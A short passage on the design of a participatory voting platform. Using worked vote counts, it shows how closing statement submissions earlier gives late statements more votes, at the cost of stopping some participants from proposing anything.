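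The closing date for submissions affects which statements have a fair chance. With 1,002 participants casting 38 votes each on 275 statements, a statement submitted with 50 participants to go would get only about seven votes unless the software gave it priority. If submissions had closed after the first 700 participants, even the last statement would probably have received about 40. But the final 300 people would then have voted without being able to propose anything, so a developer would have to decide beforehand how many participants to exclude from proposing statements in exchange for more reliable scores.
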